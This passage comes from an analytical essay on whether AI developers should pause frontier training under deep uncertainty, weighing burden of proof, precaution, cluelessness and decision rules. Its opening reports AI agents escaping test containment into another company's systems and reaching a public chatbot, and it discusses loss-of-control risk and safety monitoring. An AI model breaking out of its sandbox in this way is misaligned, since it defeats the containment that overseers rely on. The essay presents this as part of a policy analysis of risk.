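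The premise that people are exposed before a model's release was once the most doubtful, but events in 2026 made it much stronger. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that a developer should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). In another incident, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI now thinks that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but a more dangerous model could have escaped by the same routes.

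They also happened in tests and in training on tasks, where models use tools. In pretraining, a model only predicts the next token and cannot act on the world. The case for stopping as early as pretraining is that a finished model is a lasting hazard. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control every use of it and all further training, which is more intrusive than preventing its creation. InfoCom reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, delayed pretraining new models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incident. Such a delay does not depend on a warning sign, but it is far shorter than the open-ended halt that the unpredictability rule would require.

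### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, and if it fails, the defendant goes free. If critics of AI have the burden, training continues until they prove that it is dangerous, but if developers have it, training stops until they prove that it is safe. When the evidence is poor, as it is for the next frontier model, the burden of proof alone may determine whether training continues.

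Two famous statements of the precautionary principle differ on whether uncertainty alone requires action. The governments that met in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 agreed that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Turner and Hartzell note that this requires little, because a government that does nothing for some other reason, such as the cost, has not violated it. Applied to AI, the Rio wording forbids a developer to argue that it may continue training because nobody has proven the danger, but it does not oblige the developer to stop.

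The statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference in the United States is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Carolyn Raffensperger and Joel Tickner, who published the statement in a 1999 book, explain that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proving it safe. Turner and Hartzell reply that the principle does not imply this, because it does not specify who must act or pay. Anyone who wants developers to bear the burden must argue for that separately.

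There are good arguments for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model and the data, employs the people who understand them best, and will receive much of the profit. Outsiders often cannot run the necessary tests. Vredenburgh describes a related approach by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what would prevent it. AI might reach a technical limit, people might ban it, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably keep it under control. Anyone confident of survival then has to explain which of these they expect and why.

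The burden also needs a standard of proof. If developers had to prove with certainty that their models could never contribute to a catastrophe, none could succeed, and the burden would amount to a permanent ban.

### Jonas on good and bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early moral argument for treating good and bad prospects differently in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English). He thought modern technology had given people the power to change the distant future but not the ability to foresee the changes. Earlier ethics had mostly dealt with acts whose effects were near. Jonas wanted to make the uncertainty itself part of ethics, and his rule was to give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss".

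Jonas had several reasons. A large experiment can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few, just as there are more ways to miss a target than to hit it. Evolution can absorb mistakes because it works in small steps, whereas technology moves in large steps that leave little time to correct them. His most important reason was about gambling with other people's interests. Any action puts some of those interests at risk, but Jonas held that nobody may risk humanity's existence to improve life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to escape an equally great evil.

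Jonas supplies the moral premise that the argument for the unpredictability rule lacks. If he is right, a developer may not defend a small risk of extinction by pointing to the diseases that its model might cure. But Turner and Hartzell object that he never says how much more weight the prophecy of doom deserves. His rule also needs a way to separate serious prophecies from silly ones, or following it will mean taking precautions against imaginary dangers such as demons. His exception matters in practice, because a developer may claim that it has to build powerful AI to stop somebody worse from building it first. That claim also needs evidence, and a company that wants to train the model anyway is not the best judge of it.

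### The burden in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement in November 2025 as a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It limits training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. States would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. Some well-known models of 2025 exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.

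The reason for such a low limit is similar to the unpredictability rule. Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could have terrible consequences. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until later because the field "lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities", and they consider a halt too late once a dangerous model exists.

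Those who want to go ahead bear the burden of proof, but one developer could not meet it by showing that its own model was safe. The prohibition would last until the field of alignment had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed on methods that work, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a globally monitored project could proceed with care. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. None of these conditions requires a forecast of what the next model will be able to do. The agreement would begin because people cannot predict AI, but it could end once they had learned to make AI safe, even if they still could not predict it.

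The limit on computing power is imperfect because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as one of about 2.4 × 10^26 does today. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, which they call "normally a bad idea". They also acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful applications, impose costs on industry and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, so their case depends on that estimate as well as on ignorance.

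### The burden in safety cases

Developers can also bear the burden of proof by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, which includes training, so a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

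In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

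OpenAI had already shifted the burden of proof in practice. In August it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The company also adopted the same default on a smaller scale. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

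In a safety case, the developer has to bound the risk, and forecasting everything a model will be able to do is only one way to do that. The developer might instead argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that containment would prevent the model from using it, or that the model is aligned well enough not to try. Someone can therefore place the burden of proof on developers and still reject the unpredictability rule.

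The weak point of a safety case is the quality of its argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new complexity at each level of capability. The reviewers in OpenAI's plan are its own managers, and the company loses money when a training run stops. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could test models and block their training, according to Diario TI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that OpenAI's plan would be a huge improvement if the company fully implemented it, but that he does not know whether it would be enough.

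### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced a similar demand for a bound while building the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Calculations by Hans Bethe and others made this look practically impossible, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

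Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the gas would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, even when they assumed that nitrogen was extremely reactive. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were still about 1.6 times the energy released, and no bomb then under consideration could make the air that hot.

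The physicists looked for a bound because somebody had described a mechanism for destroying the world, even though nobody had observed a warning sign such as a small patch of burning air. The unpredictability rule is supposed to work the same way. They could find a bound because the mechanism was specific and they understood the physics well enough to calculate both sides of the comparison. AI developers have no equation for calculating the size at which a model becomes able to escape human control.

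A calculated bound can also be wrong. Sandberg recalls that he and his colleagues, in a paper on the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, found that for very unlikely disasters the chance of a mistake in the analysis can be greater than the calculated risk. Suppose that a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and that the risk in those cases is really 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. His remedy is to obtain several independent bounds, so that a single mistake cannot undermine them all.

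### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, and some worried that the new organisms might spread disease or cancer. In July of that year Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The letter acknowledged that the concern was about potential rather than demonstrated risks.

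The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers generally observed it. It covered only kinds of experiment for which somebody could describe a route to harm, so it was narrower than a ban on all unpredictable experiments. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more hazardous. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the feared harms did not appear.

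The biologists resumed their experiments before they could forecast what each new organism would do. They relied on secure laboratories and on weakened strains of bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and the contained experiments produced the evidence for relaxing the rules. An AI developer would need working containment to resume training on the same terms, but OpenAI's agents got past their containment at least twice in 2026.

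## The objection that unknown benefits cancel unknown harms

A developer that cannot rule out that its next model will cause a catastrophe usually cannot rule out that the model will help to cure Alzheimer's disease either. Critics of the unpredictability rule ask why the unknown harms should count for more than the unknown benefits. This is the symmetry objection, and it covers three different arguments:

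- The unknown harms and benefits of a training run are equally likely, so they cancel out and give no reason either to stop or to go on.
- Halting has unknown effects too, and some of them may be terrible, so a rule against taking unknown risks forbids halting as well as training.
- Nobody foresaw what earlier technologies such as printing would do, and it was still right to go ahead with them, so developers should go ahead with AI.

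### How unknown effects can add up to zero

Even a trivial act can have important effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. The delays change who meets whom and which children they conceive, which might result in an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Another philosopher, James Lenman, argued in 2000 that effects like these leave people clueless about which of their acts have better consequences.

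Greaves explains why the unforeseen good and bad effects of an act probably won't roughly balance. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and steps forward for heads and back for tails, many of the steps cancel, but the average distance from the starting point still grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady accumulate in a similar way, so their total is likely to matter far more than the help did.

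Their expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, can still be zero. Before the first toss, the walker is as likely to end up ahead of the starting point as behind it. Let d be the harm that the dictator would do, and let p be the probability that the dictator will come to power if the passer-by helps the old lady but not otherwise. It is also possible that the dictator will come to power only if the passer-by walks on. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities between which the evidence does not discriminate. Nothing in the evidence favours either story about the dictator, so the second also gets probability p. The possible dictator therefore changes the expected value of helping, compared with walking on, by

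p × (−d) + p × (+d) = 0

The same calculation applies to every other effect of this kind, so the passer-by can ignore them all and decide based on the effects people can foresee.

Greaves's calculation attaches the same effect to each choice, so the stakes are equal. For AI, this would mean comparing a catastrophe that happens only if the developer trains the model with the same catastrophe happening only if the developer halts. But people who say that unknown benefits cancel unknown harms usually compare a catastrophe that the model might cause with a cure that it might find. Those two effects can differ in size as well as in probability, so the calculation doesn't show that they cancel.

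### Equal odds and unequal stakes

Suppose a training run has an equal chance of doing 100 units of good and 100 units of harm. The expected value is zero, and the developer has no reason to prefer training to halting. If the possible harm is 1,000 units instead, the expected value is

½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450

and the developer should halt, even though the good outcome is just as likely as the bad one. Unknown benefits and harms therefore cancel only if both the odds and the stakes are equal.

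Few benefits could be as large as the harm of human extinction. Let V be the value of the future if nobody trains the model, G its value if somebody trains the model and all goes well, and zero the value of extinction. Training risks losing V to gain G − V. The two are equal only if G is twice V, so the model would have to make the whole future twice as good as it would otherwise be. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today. Even a cure for a disease that kills 10 million people a year would take 800 years to save that many. If a halt only delayed the cure, the developer would be giving up even less.

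One of three good replies to this is that nobody knows how good the future could be. If AI ended poverty and let people live in good health for centuries, G might be more than twice V. That is possible, but anyone who relies on it is making a claim about what AI can achieve, and not knowing how good the future could be is no evidence for that claim.

Another reply is that AI might prevent extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic. In that case the benefit is as large as the harm. Let r be the probability that humanity will die out if the model is not trained, and let q be the probability that training it will cause extinction. If the model removed every other danger and changed nothing else, training would make survival more likely only if q were smaller than r. If r were 2 per cent, the model would be worth training on these grounds with q at 1 per cent, but not at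 5 per cent.

The third reply concerns people who are ill now. Someone who will die next year without a new drug loses as many years of life from a halt as from a catastrophe. Many old or ill people might reasonably want AI companies to take large risks if they cared only about their own survival. Extinction is much worse than a missed cure because many more people would die and future generations would never live. Someone who gives little weight to future people will see a smaller difference between the two.

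### Dividing up the possibilities

The principle of indifference also gives different answers to the same question. In one of Greaves's examples, somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that every book there has a single-colour cover. Indifference gives a probability of one half that the book is red if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you list ten colours.

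If every listed outcome is treated as equally likely, the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how the outcomes are listed, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. The probability is one half if the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". It is one quarter if they are a catastrophe, a serious harm from which people recover, little change and a great benefit. If the list has 100 scenarios and only one is catastrophic, the probability is one in 100.

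The choice of list can reverse the decision. The table uses the earlier stakes, with a catastrophe worth −1,000, and generously counts every other outcome as +100.

| Possible outcomes | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of training |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | −450 |
| Four | 1/4 | −175 |
| One hundred | 1/100 | +89 |

With these stakes, the developer should halt if the probability of catastrophe is above one in eleven (about 9 per cent) and go ahead if it is below that. Supporters and opponents of training can each get the answer they want, supporters by listing additional harmless scenarios and opponents by splitting the catastrophe into several.

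Because of this problem, many philosophers have given up the principle of indifference altogether, and Lenman rejects it too. Greaves thinks they go too far. If you know only that somebody is about to toss a coin, any probability of heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Medical researchers also rely on a form of indifference when they assume a "flat" starting probability before using trial results to work out how likely a treatment is to help. Greaves therefore thinks some restricted version of the principle must be true, although nobody has yet managed to state it.

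Indifference is reasonable for the helper and the old lady because each story about helping has an exact, equally plausible counterpart about walking on. It doesn't work for the book because there is no natural list of colours. Turquoise might be a colour of its own or a shade of blue. A list of AI outcomes has the same defect. "The model helps a novice make a pathogen" could count as one outcome or as dozens, one for each pathogen.

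### Simple and complex cluelessness

In the case of the old lady, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, the evidence is symmetrical, so the unknown effects add nothing to the expected value of either choice. Cluelessness is complex if there are some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

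Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. The nets save young children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, because the survivors may have children of their own and because parents tend to have different numbers of children when fewer of them die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Some critics also fear that foreign money for health services makes governments less likely to provide good services themselves. These arguments do not come in matching pairs, so they do not simply cancel out. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires people to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

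A training run has both kinds of unknown effect. It will change when the engineers go home and whom they meet on the way, and those effects cancel in expectation, as they do for the old lady. We cannot assume the same of the new model's abilities, because there are specific reasons to expect both benefits and harms from them. Developers train models to be useful and customers pay for useful ones, so a new ability will probably have many good uses. But training also rewards whatever gets results, including methods that nobody intended, and criminals will look for harmful uses. Counting past surprises cannot settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because people report surprises so selectively.

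Some of these reasons look symmetrical but differ on closer examination. For example, a model that is good at biology might help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. The vaccine would need trials and factories, and would have to reach billions of people, while one successful attacker might be enough to start a pandemic. On the other hand, far more people want to make vaccines than pandemics, and an attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work. These differences depend on facts about biology and people, and it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly.

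Scher and colleagues worry most about losing control of a powerful AI, and this danger has no matching story in which halting training causes the same harm. People can lose control of a particular model only if somebody trains it. A halt could lead to a similar disaster if another company then trained a worse model, but the probability of that depends on who the other companies are and what they are doing. Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if we have clear reason to think that one choice makes it more probable than the other. By that standard, the risk of losing control of a new model is a foreseeable effect of training it, so the developer cannot cancel it against an unknown benefit.

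AI training is therefore mostly a case of complex cluelessness. This undermines the claim that the unknowns cancel, but it does not show that developers must halt. Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should use a set of probabilities that each fit the evidence, instead of choosing one. Suppose the set for an AI catastrophe runs from 1 to 20 per cent. With the stakes in the table, the expected value of training is +89 at 1 per cent and −120 at 20 per cent.

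Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the probabilities disagree like this:

- The liberal rule permits an act unless some other act is better on every probability in the set. The developer may either train or halt.
- The restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act is better on any probability in the set. The developer may do neither, although it has to do one or the other.
- Under the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate which of the two acts is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

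None of these rules requires the developer to halt. To reach that result, a supporter of the unpredictability rule needs a further premise, such as a reason to give the worst case extra weight. Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or whether a government should go to war, have the same structure. People generally make these decisions without feeling paralysed, so complex cluelessness may be less of an obstacle to action than it seems.

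### The unknown effects of halting

If halting training is also risky, precaution can count against halting too, whether or not unknown harms and benefits cancel. In *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined a simple formal version of precaution, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concluded that people have to apply precaution symmetrically. If a developer considers remote disasters that might follow from training, it must also consider equally remote ones that might follow from halting.

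Applying precaution symmetrically means using the same standard of evidence for both options, and one option can still turn out to be riskier than the other. A doctor who judges the dangers of operating and of not operating by the same standard will still usually find that one of them is safer.

Supporters of a technology break this requirement as often as its critics do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2004) describes how the keenest supporters of nanotechnology said that people must develop it because it can solve many of humanity's problems. He calls this a "mere possibility argument" because it draws a conclusion only from the fact that something might happen. In another of his examples, a smoker responds to the warning that cigarettes can kill by saying that thousands of other things can too, including eggs, meat and milk, and nobody can give up all of them. But the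 evidence against cigarettes is far stronger than the evidence against eggs. Likewise, "AI could cure cancer" and "AI could kill everyone" are equally weak arguments until somebody gives reasons for them.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. A strong principle, as he defined it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment that meets some minimum of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some such risk.

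Sunstein's examples show how precautions can kill people:

- Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, and some patients die while they wait.
- A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.
- If limits on arsenic make public water too expensive, people may dig private wells that contain more arsenic.
- The cost of a regulation may itself shorten lives by making people poorer. One estimate was that every $7.25 million of cost leads to one death. Sunstein did not endorse the figure, but he said that reasonable people believe in some such effect.

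AI offers similar examples. A model whose training was halted might have found a drug, or found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did. If the estimate of one death for every $7.25 million were right, a halt that cost the economy $10 billion would lead to nearly 1,400 deaths.

Sunstein thinks people overlook such costs for psychological reasons. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, so they give more weight to the harm a new technology does than to the benefits they miss without it. They also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. A patient who dies because nobody invented a drug is hard to picture, and journalists would not attribute the death to a halt in AI training.

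### A narrower precautionary principle

Supporters of a halt can avoid much of the paralysis Sunstein describes by applying the precautionary principle only to catastrophes. The strong version he criticizes covers every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, and almost any decision involves one. A rule limited to catastrophes would not forbid a halt because of a delayed drug or even 1,400 deaths. It would forbid a halt only if the halt itself could lead to a catastrophe.

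Stopping could plausibly cause harm in two ways. A less careful company or country might build a dangerous model first, or humanity might face some other catastrophe without an AI that could have prevented it. If the evidence for these dangers is as good as the evidence for the dangers of training, the rule again forbids both training and stopping. But the developer then only has to compare a short list of specific dangers, which is much easier than weighing everything that might go wrong.

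The argument about a less careful rival depends on how far behind the rival is and whether it would halt too. The argument is strong against one company stopping alone but weak against an effective halt by every leading developer. Anyone who says that a rival's model could cause a catastrophe has also accepted that such models are dangerous, and has to explain why their own would be safer. Hansson warned in 1997 that local caution may add up to global incaution, and halts by only the most careful companies could be an example.

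The argument about other catastrophes depends on how likely they are during the halt and how much the halted model would have helped. A two-month pause adds little to the risk of an unrelated pandemic, but a 30-year pause might add a lot, especially if it also stopped work on safer and more specialised AI.

Narrowed in this way, the rule gives no weight to harms that fall short of a catastrophe. If a halt delayed a drug that would have saved 5 million people, a developer who followed the rule would disregard those deaths. That seems callous, and it is hard to justify unless the risk of catastrophe from training is substantial. Giving the deaths some weight would be more humane, but it would bring the rule closer to an ordinary weighing of harms against benefits. Sunstein makes the same observation about every attempt to repair the strong principle.

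Sunstein himself considers it sensible to act against unproven dangers, and says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. He would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. Applied to AI, this approach would usually mean more testing after a failed forecast, and a halt only when there is better evidence of danger. It is much closer to the evidence rule than to the unpredictability rule.

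### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In March 2023, the same month as the open letter calling for a pause, the economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument from ignorance for going ahead with AI development, in an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen (2023) wrote that no one at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks that anyone who could replay history would still choose to have printing.

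He concludes that the right attitude to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He distrusts people who argue themselves into expecting disaster. He says a story in which everything ends is easy to tell because destroying is easier than creating, while nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will adapt to a new technology. He also says that people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future from first principles.

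Cowen anticipated the question of whether anyone would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground. He thought Americans had lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, and that this period was ending whether or not they built AI. In his view, they could only choose whether to have AI's benefits during the upheaval. Those benefits included cheap and plentiful intelligence, help with other threats to human existence, and a longer period of American leadership. He saw no realistic chance of international cooperation, and did not want to wait for China to build the technology first.

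Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it. But his essay is less agnostic than he claims, because he also predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, he has no basis for that prediction. His examples of fire and printing do not provide one, because people judge them knowing how they turned out. Looking only at successes can make a new technology seem safe even when it is not.

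### The alien starship

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. In his example, astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what will happen, and it would be absurd to conclude that the ship is harmless. Alexander had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible ones.

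On one reading, Cowen relies on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. People have made perhaps 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everybody, so the base rate of extinction from an invention is about zero. Alexander replies that an intelligent species in the human family has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, a base rate of about 100 per cent. Neither number is good evidence about AI until somebody shows that AI resembles one set of cases more than the other.

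The comparison with past inventions is weak evidence even if AI is similar to them. If every major invention had carried a 3 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 100 of them would have been 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. Surviving 100 inventions therefore makes a risk much above 3 per cent per invention hard to believe, but it does not rule out smaller risks that no government would accept from a power station.

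Another reading of the objection is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. This does not follow, because the futures need not be equally likely, just as the number of possible colours does not determine the chance that a book is red. Alexander lists things that the aliens might want, such as to study humans, buy uranium, make converts or settle on Venus. If killing everybody is one of 100 items on the list, its chance seems to be only 1 per cent. But anyone can lengthen the list by adding absurd details, as in his scenario where the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to a civilisation every 555 galactic years.

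The last reading is that people should treat a danger as unreal until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early claims that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. There was no evidence because nobody had studied the question, and the virus turned out to spread very well. A lack of evidence is not evidence of safety when nobody has looked for the danger.

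Alexander also claims that someone who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that any other number requires an argument. This rule is hard to defend because it works for a single meaningless statement, such as his "bloxors are greeblic", but fails for a set of rival ones. If bloxors might be greeblic, frumious or neither, the three possibilities cannot each have a probability of 50 per cent, because the total would be 150 per cent. The rule is the principle of indifference applied to a list of two, and he had just objected to the same principle applied to a list of 100. He based his own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, 33 per cent, on having thought about the question for a long time, not on the rule.

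### Long arguments and the end of stasis

Three of Cowen's points still hold after this criticism, though they support training less than he thought. He is right to be suspicious of long chains of reasoning. If an argument for catastrophe has nine independent steps, and each is 80 per cent likely, the probability that all nine hold is only about 13 per cent. But a low probability for one story does not make catastrophe unlikely overall, because there may be many such stories. If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 2 per cent, the probability of at least one occurring is about 18 per cent. Detailed stories about how AI will make everyone rich and healthy also have many steps, so they deserve the same suspicion.

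Cowen is also right that people may overestimate the probability of a disaster because it is easy to imagine. This is close to Sunstein's point about examples that come easily to mind. But Cowen explains the bias by saying that it is easier to destroy than to create. If so, destruction may also be easier for a powerful system with unknown goals, and some of the pessimism is justified. Jonas had a similar reason for giving bad forecasts more weight.

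Cowen's most important point, which Alexander does not discuss, is that a halt would not preserve the world as it is. A developer therefore has to compare training with what would happen during a halt, which might include new weapons, wars and rival AI projects. That comparison does not favour training by default. Cowen favours training because he expects that countries will not cooperate, that China would build the technology if America waited, and that American leadership would be better for the world. These are all medium- or long-term forecasts of the kind that his essay says nobody can make.

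## Decision rules that give the worst case extra weight

Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not justify any single set of probabilities. A developer therefore cannot calculate an ordinary expected value or show that the unknown harms and benefits of a training run cancel out. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and some give the worst outcome extra weight. If one of those is right, a developer may have to stop training even without clear evidence that its model is dangerous.

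### One choice under several rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model is worth +100 if its new abilities are benign and −1,000 if they are catastrophic. Halting is worth −10 either way, because the developer's chips stand idle and its customers wait longer.

| | New abilities are benign | New abilities are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Train | +100 | −1,000 |
| Halt | −10 | −10 |

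The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that the abilities are catastrophic, the expected value of training is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−1,000) = 100 − 1,100p

and the expected value of halting is −10. The two are equal when p is 10 per cent, so the developer should train below that and halt above it. This rule already takes severity into account. If the catastrophe were worth −1,000,000, the developer should halt whenever its probability was above about one in 9,000.

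Maximin, the simple version of precaution that Hansson examined, needs no probabilities. The developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of option a when the world is in state s, the rule is to choose the a with the highest

min over s of u(a, s)

The worst outcome is −1,000 for training and −10 for halting, so the developer halts. It would also halt if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if a benign model were worth a million.

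Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it counts missed benefits. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option in the same state:

regret(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best available outcome, is smallest. Halting falls 110 short if the abilities are benign, and training falls 990 short if they are catastrophic, so the developer again halts. But if a benign model were worth more than 980, minimax regret would favour training while maximin still favoured halting. Steel points out that precaution cannot consist of both rules, because they conflict.

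A developer may know too little to settle on one probability but enough to settle on a range. Let P be the set of probabilities that fit the evidence. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for this case in 1989, which is to choose the option a with the highest

min over p in P of EVₚ(a)

where EVₚ(a) is the expected value of a if the probability is p. In words, the developer works out each option's expected value on every probability in the range, and compares the lowest results. If the range is 1 to 30 per cent, the lowest expected value of training is −230, and the developer halts. If the range is 1 to 8 per cent, the lowest is +12, and the developer trains. Only the top of the range matters here, and the developer halts if it is above 10 per cent. If the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

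In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects that this rule makes people act as if their worst estimate were correct. He thinks such pessimism may be rational but is surely not rationally required.

Another economist, Leonid Hurwicz, suggested a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best. The developer gives the worst outcome a weight w and the best outcome the rest:

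w × (worst outcome) + (1 − w) × (best outcome)

For training, this comes to 100 − 1,100w, so the developer halts if w is more than 10 per cent. With two outcomes, w takes the place of p in the expected value formula. But the developer should base p on the evidence and choose w according to how cautious it wants to be.

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) describes a version of this compromise for a range of probabilities. This version takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values instead of the worst and best outcomes. For a range of 1 to 30 per cent, the two values are −230 and +89, and the developer halts if the lower one gets more than about 31 per cent of the weight.

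Maximality is the most permissive of these rules. Option a beats option b only if

EVₚ(a) > EVₚ(b) for every p in P

and the developer may choose any option that no other option beats. In a choice between two options, it agrees with the liberal rule that Greaves considers. If the range is 1 to 30 per cent, training is better at the bottom and halting is better at the top, so the developer may do either. It must train if the range is 1 to 8 per cent, and halt if the range is 12 to 30 per cent.

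The rules therefore give different answers for the same developer with the same evidence. Anyone who uses deep uncertainty to argue for a halt has to show why one of the pessimistic rules is better than the permissive one.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash, so maximin favours the dull job. Harsanyi thought people should estimate probabilities, however roughly, and maximise expected value.

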